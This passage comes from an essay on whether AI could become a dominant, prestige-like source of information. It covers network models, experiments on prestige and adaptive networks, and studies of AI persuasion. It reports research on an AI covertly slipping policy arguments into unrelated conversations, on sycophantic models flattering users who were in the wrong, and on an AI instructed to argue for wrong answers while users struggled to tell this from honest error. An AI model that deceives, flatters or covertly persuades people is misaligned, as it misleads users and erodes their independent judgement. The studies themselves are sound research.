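A network can be strongly hierarchical without having one dominant centre, and a rough calculation from the production rule suggests that these two settings differ in this way. A university with a 1% lead in past placements gets a lead of β × (1 − p)% in new ones. At β = 1 and p = 0.007, that is 0.993%, so the lead slowly shrinks. Chance still creates large inequalities because they take so long to fade, but the effective number of sources stays at about 42 out of 112 universities. At β = 2 and p = 0.4, the new lead is 1.2%, so it grows, and a single university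 eventually supplies about 60% of all professors. The Gini coefficient, the standard measure of inequality that Lee and colleagues used in their match, is roughly 0.6 in both cases. Their further comparisons with the real networks used β = 1, the version without a dominant centre.

In those comparisons, faculty production better reproduced how central each university was, while local homophily better reproduced which universities were visible to which others. Lee and colleagues think real hiring probably mixes the two.

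Whether the simulated universities started out equal usually made little difference to the overall inequality. But once the hierarchy had formed, universities barely moved within it. After the simulation had replaced every business professor once, 93% of the universities in the top fifth had started there. History may affect who ends up at the top more than how unequal a network becomes.

### Centres that form because links are costly

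In some economic models, a single centre can emerge without prestige. In Bala and Goyal's *A Noncooperative Model of Network Formation* (2000), whoever starts a link spends all the time or money it requires. That person gains access to what the other knows and, with some loss or delay, to what the other hears from further contacts. When people weigh the time or money against the information they gain, they quickly form simple networks such as a star or a wheel.

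In a star network of ten people, one link to the person in the middle brings everyone else within two steps. In a wheel, people pass information round a ring and nobody is central. This works if nothing gets lost on the way, which is implausible in a large population. Hojman and Szeidl, in *Core and periphery in networks*, assume that information loses value with distance and that each extra contact adds less than the last. The only equilibrium in their model is a star in which everyone else maintains one link to the centre, while the centre maintains none and is better off than the rest.

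Goyal (2018) points out in *Heterogeneity and Networks* that statistical physicists usually explain unequal networks by assuming that newcomers link to whoever already has many links. In the economic models, nobody is drawn to popularity as such, but people pursuing their goals can still form a star, a network in which everyone links to one centre. Chellappoo's objection to prestige bias, that people may just be pursuing their goals, is therefore weaker against dominance than it first appears.

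Galeotti and Goyal (2010), in *The Law of the Few*, added a choice between gathering information and asking someone who already has it. Each unit of information costs c to gather, and each link to a person one can ask costs k. In their example, y units of information are worth ln(1 + y) and c is 0.5. Someone working alone gathers one unit, for a net benefit of 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19. If a link costs 0.30, asking a person who already has that unit gives a net benefit of 0.39. Everyone would therefore rather ask than gather, as long as someone else has gathered the information.

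In every strict equilibrium, meaning one where anybody who changed course would be worse off, one or a few people gather all the information and everyone else links to each of them. When a link costs between 0.25 and 0.50, there is only one gatherer. Below 0.25 there can be more, because someone with only part of the information is then also worth asking.

The person in the middle has little reason to gather as much as the group needs, because they don't count the benefit to others. With ten people, the gatherer stops at one unit, although 19 would be best for the group. When information can travel further than one link, Galeotti and Goyal also find equilibria with a "connector", who gathers nothing but dominates the routes between the people who do.

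Galeotti and Goyal assume that nobody misleads anyone, that information has no price, and that a unit of information from one person is as good as a unit from another. The last assumption strongly favours concentration, because it removes any reason to ask for a second opinion. Their model also predicts that the number of people who gather information stays about the same as the group grows, so their share of the group falls towards zero. The surveys they cite found less concentration, with many small centres. In one, 20% of 4,000 people were the main source of information for the rest, and in another, 25% of 1,400 people knew a great deal about everyday products and others often consulted them.

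### When a very attractive source arrives

Galeotti and Goyal's model gives the most extreme prediction for a newcomer. If one member of the group can gather information with even slightly less effort than the rest, that member becomes the only hub, as long as links don't take too much effort to form. This holds even when links take so little effort that several equal gatherers could coexist. If a rival were also worth asking, everyone else would ask both, and the more efficient gatherer would ask the rival. The more efficient gatherer wants more information in total than anyone else does, and the rival would have access to all of it. Since this is more than the rival would ever work to get, the rival would stop gathering.

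In the ten-person example, the newcomer with a 10% cost advantage gathers either all of the information or about 80% of it. In the second case, the others gather about 0.03 units each, and nobody asks them for it.

The endorsement model has no such advantages, but it is easy to add one. Suppose people are a times as likely to choose the newcomer as an equally endorsed rival, and let d be the strength of deference as a fraction of its critical value. With the root-degree score, a large group and no preference for similar rank, a newcomer that starts with no endorsements takes over if

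ln a > 2(d − 1 − ln d)

| Deference, as a share of the critical value | Advantage the newcomer needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | Any |
| 75% | 1.08 times as attractive |
| 50% | 1.5 times |
| 25% | 3.6 times |

At 50%, the newcomer finds it hardest to grow when it has four times the average number of endorsements. Deference alone then brings it 2.7 times the average number of new endorsements, too few to keep its place. To get past that point, it has to be 4/2.7, or about 1.5, times as attractive as other sources. After that, its existing endorsements bring in enough new ones for it to keep growing. A source with no advantage in attractiveness could also keep growing if it started with around 12 times the average number of endorsements.

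So deference well below the critical value may still be enough for the newcomer to take over if it really is more attractive. But if people treat a source far from their own rank as they treat a person far from it, the preference for similar rank would raise these figures, perhaps so far that no advantage is sufficient.

Proportional feedback, as in the hiring model at β = 1, also leads to one centre taking over, but much more slowly. If departments were 10% more likely to choose one university than its past placements justified, and 0.7% of hires stayed random, that university's share would rise towards 92%. Starting from an equal share, it would need roughly 50 complete turnovers of the profession to reach half. That would take well over a thousand years for professors, but about a year where people can change sources in a week.

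These predictions all assume that the advantage lasts and that everyone sees it the same way, and they leave little room for people to check how good a source is. In *A meritocratic network formation model for the rise of social media influencers* (Pagan, Mei and colleagues, 2021), users keep searching for the best provider of content, and a provider's expected number of followers is inversely proportional to its rank in quality. The best provider can expect twice as many followers as the second and three times as many as the third. Among 100 providers, the best would have about 19% of all follower links. A newcomer who is better than everyone else should therefore get the largest share of follower links, but far from all of them.

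In *Emergence of opinion leaders in reference networks*, Ito, Ohtsuki and Sasaki went further by letting agents drop sources that performed badly. The 100 agents answered yes-or-no questions, first alone and then by majority vote with up to five sources. They replaced any source whose recent record fell below a threshold with one picked at random. The most able agents became leaders, but follower counts were roughly exponentially distributed, with no single centre. Random replacement is an important reason for this, because it means that a source's popularity doesn't attract new followers.

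When Ito and colleagues made agents stricter by raising the threshold, followers gathered less around the most able agents, and the group gave fewer correct answers on average. Strict agents probably drop good sources too often after a short run of bad luck. Some tolerance of error helps people stay with a good source, and it also makes the network more centralised.

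## Whether people gather around prestigious sources

The agents in the prophet model gather around a leader because the rules make them, but people may not. Experiments have tested parts of the models on volunteers, mainly whether people follow a crowd and whether they still do when they can see who is good at the task. If people ignored crowds, there would be much less reason to expect their networks to reorganise around an AI.

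### What visible popularity does

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, set up a music website and recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a site for teenagers. Visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. Salganik and colleagues randomly assigned the rest to eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. The download counts in every world started at zero.

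The eight worlds had the same songs and the same sort of visitors, so they were in effect eight runs of the same history. In all eight, downloads were more unequal than in the group that saw no download counts. A song's success also varied more between worlds than between random halves of that group. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the group without counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

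In a second experiment, the site listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. Success became even more unequal and harder to predict. This fits the endorsement model, in which stronger deference produces a steeper hierarchy and early luck can decide who leads it. But the list may have caused some of this effect without any deference, since people tend to try whatever is at the top.

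Songs are also a fairly easy case. There was no right answer, and each visitor took part only once, so nobody could learn from experience that the popular songs were disappointing.

### Reposts on Twitter

*Prestige bias drives the viral spread of content reposted by influencers* tests something closer to prestige, because it studies people instead of songs. The data cover 14.9 million users of Japanese-language Twitter in October 2021. The researchers ranked users by how regularly their own posts attracted many reposts, then looked at what happened when these users reposted other people's posts.

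Twitter's data did not show who had reposted from whom, so the researchers reconstructed each user's timeline from lists of followers and generally assumed that a user had got a post from the most recent person to share it. A "view" in the table means a repost would have appeared in somebody's timeline. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Posts | Top 1%'s share of views | Top 1%'s share of onward reposts | Onward reposts per view, relative to other users |
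|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 58.0% | 53.3% | 0.83 times |
| Posts with over 5,000 reposts | 40.6% | 47.7% | 1.33 times |

Across all posts, people were slightly less likely to pass on a repost from a top user than one from anybody else. The top 1% accounted for half of the flow because so many people saw what they shared. Their reposts led to more onward sharing per view only when the post was already very popular, and even this may be partly an artefact. A successful repost by an influencer helps a post to pass 5,000, so selecting posts above that threshold favours cases in which influencers succeeded.

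Influencers might also choose better posts, so the researchers ran a regression that controlled for each post's appeal and the reposter's follower count. The odds that a view led to another repost were about 1.8 times as high for the top 1% of users as for the bottom half. Among equally influential users, those with more followers tended to get fewer further reposts per view, which helps explain the low figure for all posts in the table. The regression did not control for how readily each reader reposts in general, and influencers' followers may be people who repost a lot.

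So prestige probably has an effect on Twitter, but it is moderate and depends on the content. *Prestige does not affect the cultural transmission of novel controversial arguments* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2020) found that the prestige of the source made no difference in an online experiment where participants passed arguments along a chain. The Twitter network was also far from having a single centre, as the top 1% consisted of about 160,000 accounts.

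### Prestige when skill is visible

The people behind influential accounts may have good judgement, so the Twitter data can't show whether others defer to their status or sensibly choose them as sources. Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020) separated the two in an online quiz, reported in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*. The quiz had 100 questions with two possible answers each, and its 269 players were in 30 groups of up to ten. Instead of answering a question themselves, players could click "Ask Someone Else" and copy a group member who had answered it.

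For the first 40 questions, players who chose to copy saw the others' scores in 20 of the groups and only random ID numbers in the other ten. For the last 60 questions, players who wanted to copy had to choose between two pieces of information. One was always the number of times others had copied each person during the first 40 questions, a very simple measure of prestige. The percentages below are converted from the estimates of Brand and colleagues' statistical model.

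| What earlier copying was based on | Alternative to the copy count | Chose the copy count | 89% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | ID numbers | 96% | 79–99% |
| Scores | Scores | 3% | 0.4–14% |
| ID numbers | ID numbers | 83% | 45–97% |

Players relied heavily on prestige (how often others had copied a person) when they couldn't see skill directly, but chose to look at it only about 3% of the time when they could. Players who looked at the copy count then copied the most-copied person available 97.6% of the time.

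The last row, where the copy count was worthless because the earlier copying had been based on random numbers, is less reassuring. Brand and colleagues report no strong evidence that players preferred the count to the ID numbers, but the interval is so wide that players may have been indifferent or may have chosen the worthless count almost every time. The experiment shows that people stop relying on prestige when they can see skill, but it doesn't show that they ignore prestige that doesn't reflect skill. The second point matters more for whether one centre can take over.

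Leaders did emerge where scores had been visible. In 16 of those 20 groups, the others copied one person more than ten times, compared with only two of the ten groups without scores. The three best players in the whole experiment, who each got over 90% of the questions right, were in groups without scores. They never became prestigious because nobody could see how good they were, and the others copied them only two, three and five times.

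Most players rarely copied anyone. Of the 225 who finished, 155 copied on fewer than ten questions. Average scores did not differ reliably between the three versions of the quiz. When people mostly rely on themselves, that limits how far any leader can dominate, even if they strongly prefer that leader when they do ask someone.

An earlier experiment had a different result when skill was visible. Jiménez and Mesoudi report that Atkisson and colleagues had participants design virtual arrowheads over three hunting seasons. In the first two, participants could see how long other people had supposedly looked at each design. In the third, they could also see how well the designs had scored. They used the two cues about equally, even though viewing time was unrelated to success. Jiménez and Mesoudi suggest that participants may have got used to relying on prestige in the first two seasons and continued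 to do so in the third.

That explanation fits the quiz, where the players who preferred scores had seen them from the start. In a pilot study in Finland, Brand and colleagues also found that when information about success was costly, participants used prestige as much as when it was the only information they had. So it is hard to give a single figure for how often people follow prestige when they can see skill. They seem to do so rarely when the evidence of skill is free and familiar, and much more often when it is costly or arrives late.

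### Groups that can change their links

The quiz players made a new choice about whom to copy each time. Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds*, studied lasting links, which are closer to those in the network models. In two experiments with 719 and 702 participants, groups of 12 played 20 rounds. In each round, participants estimated the correlation between two quantities in a scatter plot, on a scale from 0 to 1.

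Participants in each group estimated the same correlation, but some got clear plots and others got plots with few points or misleading outliers. Nobody knew who had the better plots. Participants made a guess, saw the guesses of up to three others, and could then revise their own. In the main version, they then saw how well everyone had done and could change whom they followed. In another version, each person had the same three contacts throughout.

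The groups that could change their links became more centralised over time, and the most popular members were usually the most accurate. The correlation between popularity and performance was 0.62 when participants saw everybody's results, 0.3 when they saw only their own, and 0.2 when they saw none.

Changeable networks were also more accurate than fixed ones, with 17% lower individual error and 18% lower error in the group average. The reductions were 36% and 40% in rounds 6–10 and 16–20, when people had had time to find good sources.

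At round 11, Almaatouq and colleagues reshuffled the quality of the plots, again without telling anyone, so some of the best performers suddenly had poor information. While people tried other sources, the networks became slightly less centralised, by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 (no leader) to 1 (a perfect star). The networks then settled into a pattern that suited the new distribution of information. In the endorsement model, a hub can survive long after deference has weakened, but the only evidence of worth in that model is other people's endorsements, whereas these participants saw fresh results after every round.

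The experiment could not easily have produced a single dominant source. Even if everyone had used all three links and agreed on the best three people, the effective number of sources would have been about three. This may have been an advantage. When Almaatouq and colleagues averaged only the best performers' guesses, the results improved as they dropped the weakest members, but relying on the single best person was worse than averaging a few good ones, because the errors of several people partly cancel out.

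For the same reason, even the best members benefited from the network. The person who is best on average isn't best on every plot, and participants tended to keep their first guess when it was accurate and move towards others' guesses when it wasn't. The average of a whole group with changeable links had 16% lower error than the best person in a group whose members worked alone.

### Groups that cannot

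The results were much worse when the experimenters assigned the leaders their position. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, describes an experiment that he first published with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola in 2017. Its 1,360 participants estimated things like the number of sweets in a jar or the calories in a plate of food. They made a first guess and revised it twice. Before each revision, people in the network groups saw the average guess of their contacts.

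Each of the 13 trials had two networks of 40 people. In one network everybody had the same number of contacts, and in the other a central person had far more than the rest. Another 320 people revised their guesses without seeing anyone else's. Nobody learned how accurate they or their contacts were or could change contacts.

Estimates in the equal networks became more accurate. Becker attributes this to people with better guesses revising them less, which moves the others' estimates towards theirs. In the centralised networks, the group's estimate was as likely to get worse as to get better, because it depended heavily on the person in the middle.

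For example, suppose 40 people guess how many sweets are in a jar that holds 500. One person is in contact with all the others, who have no other contacts and guess 450 on average. Everyone then revises their guess by moving halfway towards the average of their contacts' guesses. If the central person first guessed 550, the group average moves to the correct 500. If the central person first guessed 700, the group average moves from about 456 to 575, and its error rises from 44 to 75.

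The two experiments are compatible because a central position amplifies whatever the person in it believes. In the scatter-plot experiment, people gave that position to members with good records and could take it away. In Becker's experiment, the position was unrelated to skill, and the other participants could not change it and did not know that anyone was central. The central person therefore had influence without prestige, as does someone who controls the only route to a piece of information.

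Neither experiment included the most worrying case, in which a leader earns the position through skill, gets worse, and keeps the followers because they can't leave or don't notice. Leaders did get worse in the scatter-plot experiment, but people were free to leave them. People couldn't leave in Becker's experiment, but the leader hadn't earned their trust beforehand.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much depends on the shape of the network. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property for the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and concluded that the effect of centralisation also depends on how people's first guesses are spread. The jar example helps explain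 why. When the crowd averages 450, any guess by the central person between 450 and about 640 improves the group's estimate. A leader can be more wrong than the crowd and still help, as long as the two are wrong in opposite directions. If the crowd is already right on average, almost any strong leader will make the group's estimate worse.

People may also not respond to one another in the way these calculations assume. Denton, Feldman and Johannemann (2026), in *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions*, reanalysed the scatter-plot data and found that, under many conditions, a model in which people move towards clusters of similar answers fitted better than one in which they take an average. Suppose someone thinks that none of the jelly beans in a jar are red, and five others say that all of them are. An equal average of the six guesses is 83%, but someone who follows the cluster will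 probably say 100%. If people generally behave this way, a leader with an unusual opinion has little influence alone but much more once a few followers repeat it.

### When status outlasts skill

Outside the laboratory, people can go on respecting someone for a skill that has lost its value. The Tsimane's respect for good hunters may be an example, since hunting is becoming less important in the village that researchers studied. According to Jiménez and Mesoudi, the researchers suggested that this respect is left over from older values. It did little harm there, because influence over the community had moved to people with formal education and fluent Spanish.

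The danger is greater when people still take the advice. Deference helps a group only if its members get good feedback on who is accurate and can change whom they follow. In simulations by Almaatouq and colleagues, the advantage of changeable links shrank as information about other agents' performance became less reliable, until the group did no better than agents working alone. Changing links quickly worked better when agents' skill shifted often, but changing them more slowly eventually led to lower errors when skill shifted rarely, because agents had longer to learn who was good.

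If a source keeps its status after losing its skill, the same deference spreads its errors. The scatter-plot groups avoided this under unusually favourable conditions. They saw the results after every round and could follow other people without penalty. Almaatouq and colleagues warn that small changes in the setting could alter the outcome. Feedback on everyday advice is often far worse. Someone who asks how to invest for retirement may wait decades to find out whether the answer was good, and by then may have recommended the adviser to others.

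## Where an AI's influence differs from a prestigious person's

An AI could take the prophet's place only if people responded to it as the simulated agents respond to the prophet. Together, the prestige models assume that a leader draws interest to itself, learns from the people who consult it and gives everyone the same message. They also assume that its influence doesn't depend on its being right, and that other people can see who defers to it. None of these assumptions fits AI exactly, and changing them to fit AI doesn't always make dominance less likely.

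### Interest in the topic, not the source

Every conversation with a prophet leaves the listener remembering the prophet's name, but someone who asks an AI about mortgages mostly comes away thinking about mortgages rather than the AI.

The balance equation for the prophet shows how much this matters. Suppose only a fraction s of the conversations with a source leave its own name behind, and the rest leave other names just as forcefully. The source's eventual share of the changeable memory is then

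x = s × fP / (fP + 1 − f)

which is s times the earlier result. A source with P = 10 and 20% of the conversations would get 71% of the interest if it always promoted itself. If it did so one time in ten, it would get only 7%, while the subjects it talked about would get another 64%. An ordinary agent with as many conversations would get 20%. So an AI that answers questions about other things makes a poor prophet for itself, but it could do a great deal for the people, products and ideas it mentions.

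An AI can be very persuasive in a single conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested persuasion on 6,923 people. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human. The AI moved opinion by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

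The AI's advantage seems to come from the quantity it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Seven leading models were also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 people, which Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) report in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*.

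In these experiments, people had agreed to take part, and the conversation was about a set subject from the start. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that had to wait for its subject to come up. The 3,160 participants used a purpose-built chatbot for four weeks to get used to it, then for eight more weeks in one of three randomly assigned groups. In one group, the chatbot argued against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

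| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Change on a three-question scale | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |

The 1-point change is too small to distinguish from zero, though the effect on the more sensitive three-question scale is just detectable.

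A lack of openings to mention basic income explains only part of the difference. The chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never saw it mentioned. But even for people who received the argument, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations. Missed exposure therefore accounts for a factor of two in the roughly tenfold gap, and the weakness of a passing mention accounts for a factor of about five. The covert mentions had a median length of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who had more openings for the subject heard the argument more than twice as often as those with few, but they didn't change their minds any more than the others did.

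Participants also partly noticed what was going on. The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was slightly less willing to keep using it, although its members sent about as many messages as other participants during the study.

Persuasion also wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. To keep influencing people's opinions on a subject, an AI would have to discuss it with them repeatedly, and users rarely give it the chance. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, elections and voting came up in about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in late September 2026.

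The covert chatbot's instructions were deliberately restrained. A determined company could probably do better by training a model to be more persuasive or controlling which sources it draws on. An AI also doesn't need to find an opening when the user asks about the subject directly. The experiment is good evidence against an AI gaining influence by slipping its own concerns into unrelated conversations, as the prophet does, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of slanted answers to questions that people ask anyway.

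People may also return to an AI that never mentions itself because it was helpful. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss personal relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Ratings of its competence and usefulness each rose by about 0.14 points per session. This gain is slow and depends on users finding the answers useful, whereas the prophet gains from every conversation whether or not they do.

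### A hub that passes on little of what it hears

A hub in Rosvall and Sneppen's models stays well informed because each conversation brings news that it can use in the next one. Suppose Garth tells an AI in the morning that a supplier has gone bankrupt, and Diane asks the same AI about that supplier in the afternoon. A human hub would tell her about the bankruptcy, but an AI usually wouldn't, because it keeps their conversations separate.

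Garth's news could still reach Diane through the AI, but each route has a limitation:

- Retrieval means that the AI searches the web or a set of documents while it answers. It can be very quick, but somebody has to have put the news where the AI can find it.
- Stored memory carries information from one conversation to a later one, normally with the same user. In one version of Akbulut and colleagues' chatbot, a summary of each person's earlier sessions, updated at the end of each day, shaped later conversations with that person only.
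- Later training changes the model for everyone. Bu, Melatos and Evans (2025), in *How trust networks shape students' opinions*, note that it typically happens a few months after users give their feedback.

An AI with 100 million users therefore receives an enormous amount of news but passes on hardly any of it while it is fresh. Colleagues are still better sources on questions such as who is about to resign or which supplier has become unreliable. This makes it harder for an AI to control how information passes between people, at least for private and local news. A company could remove much of this barrier by letting one assistant read all its employees' messages.

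The delay matters much less for published information. An AI can learn from books and websites without any contacts, and retrieval fills in much of what has happened since its training. Rosvall and Sneppen's agents have no such sources and can learn about one another only through gossip.

Training on user feedback also teaches an AI which answers people like. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, warn that users' positive ratings can make models more flattering, because developers train models to match immediate preferences. An AI trained on approval may therefore become more agreeable without becoming better informed.

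*AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes AI as a producer, mediator and receiver of information, and argues that the way developers build it can give it hidden influence over people's ideas. If what users write eventually shapes the model, and the model's answers shape what they write next, the result is a feedback loop. The delay before users' writing affects the model slows this loop but doesn't break it. Studying how the loop affects a group's beliefs requires models of information networks that include an AI source.

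### Different flattery, similar answers

The prophet has the same effect on every listener, while an AI adapts to each user. But the evidence suggests that an AI adapts how approving it is more than the substance of its answers, so it might still pull everyone in one direction.

Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models available in 2025 with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but in 51% of cases the models answered that the writer was not at fault.

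Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or non-flattering AI. The flattering version left people 25% more convinced they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

Flattery helps an AI win attention, but its effect on belief is less clear. Suppose two flatmates argue about the cleaning, and each asks the same AI who is to blame. If the AI agrees with both, it strengthens their opinions without moving them towards a view of its own. Measured by influence weight, their final disagreement still comes mostly from what they thought at the start.

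Flattery can also help an AI change someone's mind. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that flattery had the strongest association with success of the strategies they examined in persuasive conversations. Praising someone's question may make them more willing to accept that their answer is wrong.

Tailoring answers to a user's personal details seems to matter less than one might expect. Akbulut and colleagues compared an ordinary chatbot with one that remembered earlier sessions and one given a profile of the user from a survey. People clearly noticed the personalisation, but they felt no closer to the personalised chatbots and were no more likely to accept impossible suggestions from them. After the first session they were less inclined to follow the personalised advice, though this difference later narrowed.

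By the end of the five days, people in two of the three groups felt less comfortable asking other people for advice, but those whose chatbot had the survey profile did not. Such a decline could help an AI dominate, since people who stop asking friends have fewer alternatives to it. But everyone in the study talked to some version of the chatbot, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline the AI caused.

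*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence that AI systems give similar answers. The study put 100 open-ended questions to a large set of models, 50 times each, and measured how close the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. A single model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82.

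These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar any two sensible answers to the same question would be. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question also scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers. One idea can still be very common. When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river.

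The debate lacked a comparison with people until Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) provided one in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They gave 390 questions in 13 languages to 23 models with publicly available weights, and compared the models' answers with ones that volunteers had already written to the same questions.

| Two answers to the same question from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
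| The same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in 12 of the 13 languages, all except Basque. The models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers', but cutting them all to the same length barely changed the gap between a single model and people. Davey and colleagues did not repeat that check for different models, so a shared style may explain part of the smaller gap between different models and people.

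It is more worrying when models make the same mistakes than when they use the same metaphors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models often agree even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the other models sometimes outvoted it.

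*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three models on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 would mean unrelated and 1 would mean identical apart from scale. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. A standard formula shows what this does to the value of a second opinion. If n equally good forecasters have errors that correlate at r, their average is as reliable as the average of

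n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1 independent forecasters, whereas the three models are worth 1.2. Adding ever more sources of the same kind would raise these figures to at most 5 for people and 1.3 for models.

So if a user splits her questions evenly among three AI companies, her effective number of sources is three, but she gets little more than one independent opinion. People could come to depend on nearly a single source of belief without any one system winning most of the attention. This is probably the most important change to the prestige models, where a rival leader would at least spread a different name.

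AI models' flattery and the similarity of their answers mostly affect different questions. People usually already have a view of their own quarrels, and an AI tends to support it. They often have no view on a point of Colombian law, and there the models may give everyone the same answer. An AI should therefore influence beliefs most where users know least, which is also where they are least likely to spot an error.

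### Whether a bad record reduces influence

The prophet in Rosvall and Sneppen's simulation has no record of being right or wrong. They mention trust, and interests that depend on how reliable the news has been, as possible extensions, but include neither. Real users can notice an AI's mistakes, so it might lose its position by being wrong, which cannot happen to the prophet.

Jones and colleagues tested this directly. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth it always argued against the participant's answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

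Jones and colleagues report that participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation took the AI's record into account. These participants came to agree with a previously helpful AI 67% of the time and with a previously unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which was not a reliable difference, even though the unhelpful AI had given four wrong answers in a row.

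Even with feedback, a bad record did not always stop people from following the AI. In the first experiment, the final question was one the participant had felt especially unsure about. The AI with the perfect record persuaded 95% of people, and the one that had been wrong every time persuaded 61%. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

People also found it hard to tell why an AI was wrong. Those who had talked to the consistently wrong version thought it almost equally likely that it had made honest errors and that somebody had told it to mislead them, which was the true explanation. If people mistake deliberate errors for honest ones, they will be slow to suspect that an AI has a hidden aim.

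In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, which compared AI with human advisers, participants sided with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. A record of helpful advice also raised agreement with the AI more than with the human. The conversations were short, the model was an older one instructed to be as persuasive as possible, and the participants in the first two experiments were psychology students. People probably give way to an ordinary assistant less often than they did in these experiments, but the effect of feedback about an adviser's record seems likely to hold more widely.

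Two other experiments suggest that people react to AI errors, though not very strongly. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) measured what people would pay to use an AI tool that draws diagrams. Participants offered an average of $0.27 after seeing one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five, a drop of only 22% from one error to five. Errors on easy tasks lowered offers no more than errors on hard ones, even though failing at something easy might seem a worse sign.

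In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people revised their own judgement in response to an AI recommendation 22.0% of the time. After a recommendation that they had good reason to think was obviously wrong, they did so 10.7% of the time on the next task. But adjusting for the kind of person and the kind of task removed much of this difference. People who often hold extreme views are more likely to see the AI as obviously wrong, and may follow it less regardless of whether it has just seemed wrong.

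Errors can't damage a reputation if nobody notices them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had made things up. False and true claims were also about equally persuasive.

Most people also judge an AI partly by what others say about it. Bu and colleagues simulated students who were trying to work out how good an AI tool was. Some used it and learned from their marks, others didn't, and all adjusted their opinions towards those of classmates they trusted. When everyone trusted everyone else, the whole class eventually reached the correct estimate. A single student who refused to change a wrong opinion prevented this, and the others wavered between that student's estimate and the correct one for as long as the simulation ran. Where students distrusted one another, each settled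 on an opinion, but only a minority were right.

The students in Bu and colleagues' simulation don't choose whether to use the tool in response to what they learn, so it can't show whether users would abandon the tool. But it does suggest that a stubborn enthusiast could protect a poor AI's reputation, or a stubborn sceptic could hold back a good one's, even when students get regular feedback from their marks.

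Whether a record of accuracy limits dominance depends on the subject. A programmer who runs code written by an AI finds out within seconds whether it works, but may never find out whether the AI was right about a historical event. People who have found an AI reliable on questions they can check may then trust it on questions they can't, much as they defer to a prestigious person on subjects outside that person's expertise. This makes an AI that is usually right more likely to dominate, and gives people little protection from one that is wrong only on questions that nobody checks.

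### Following an AI in private

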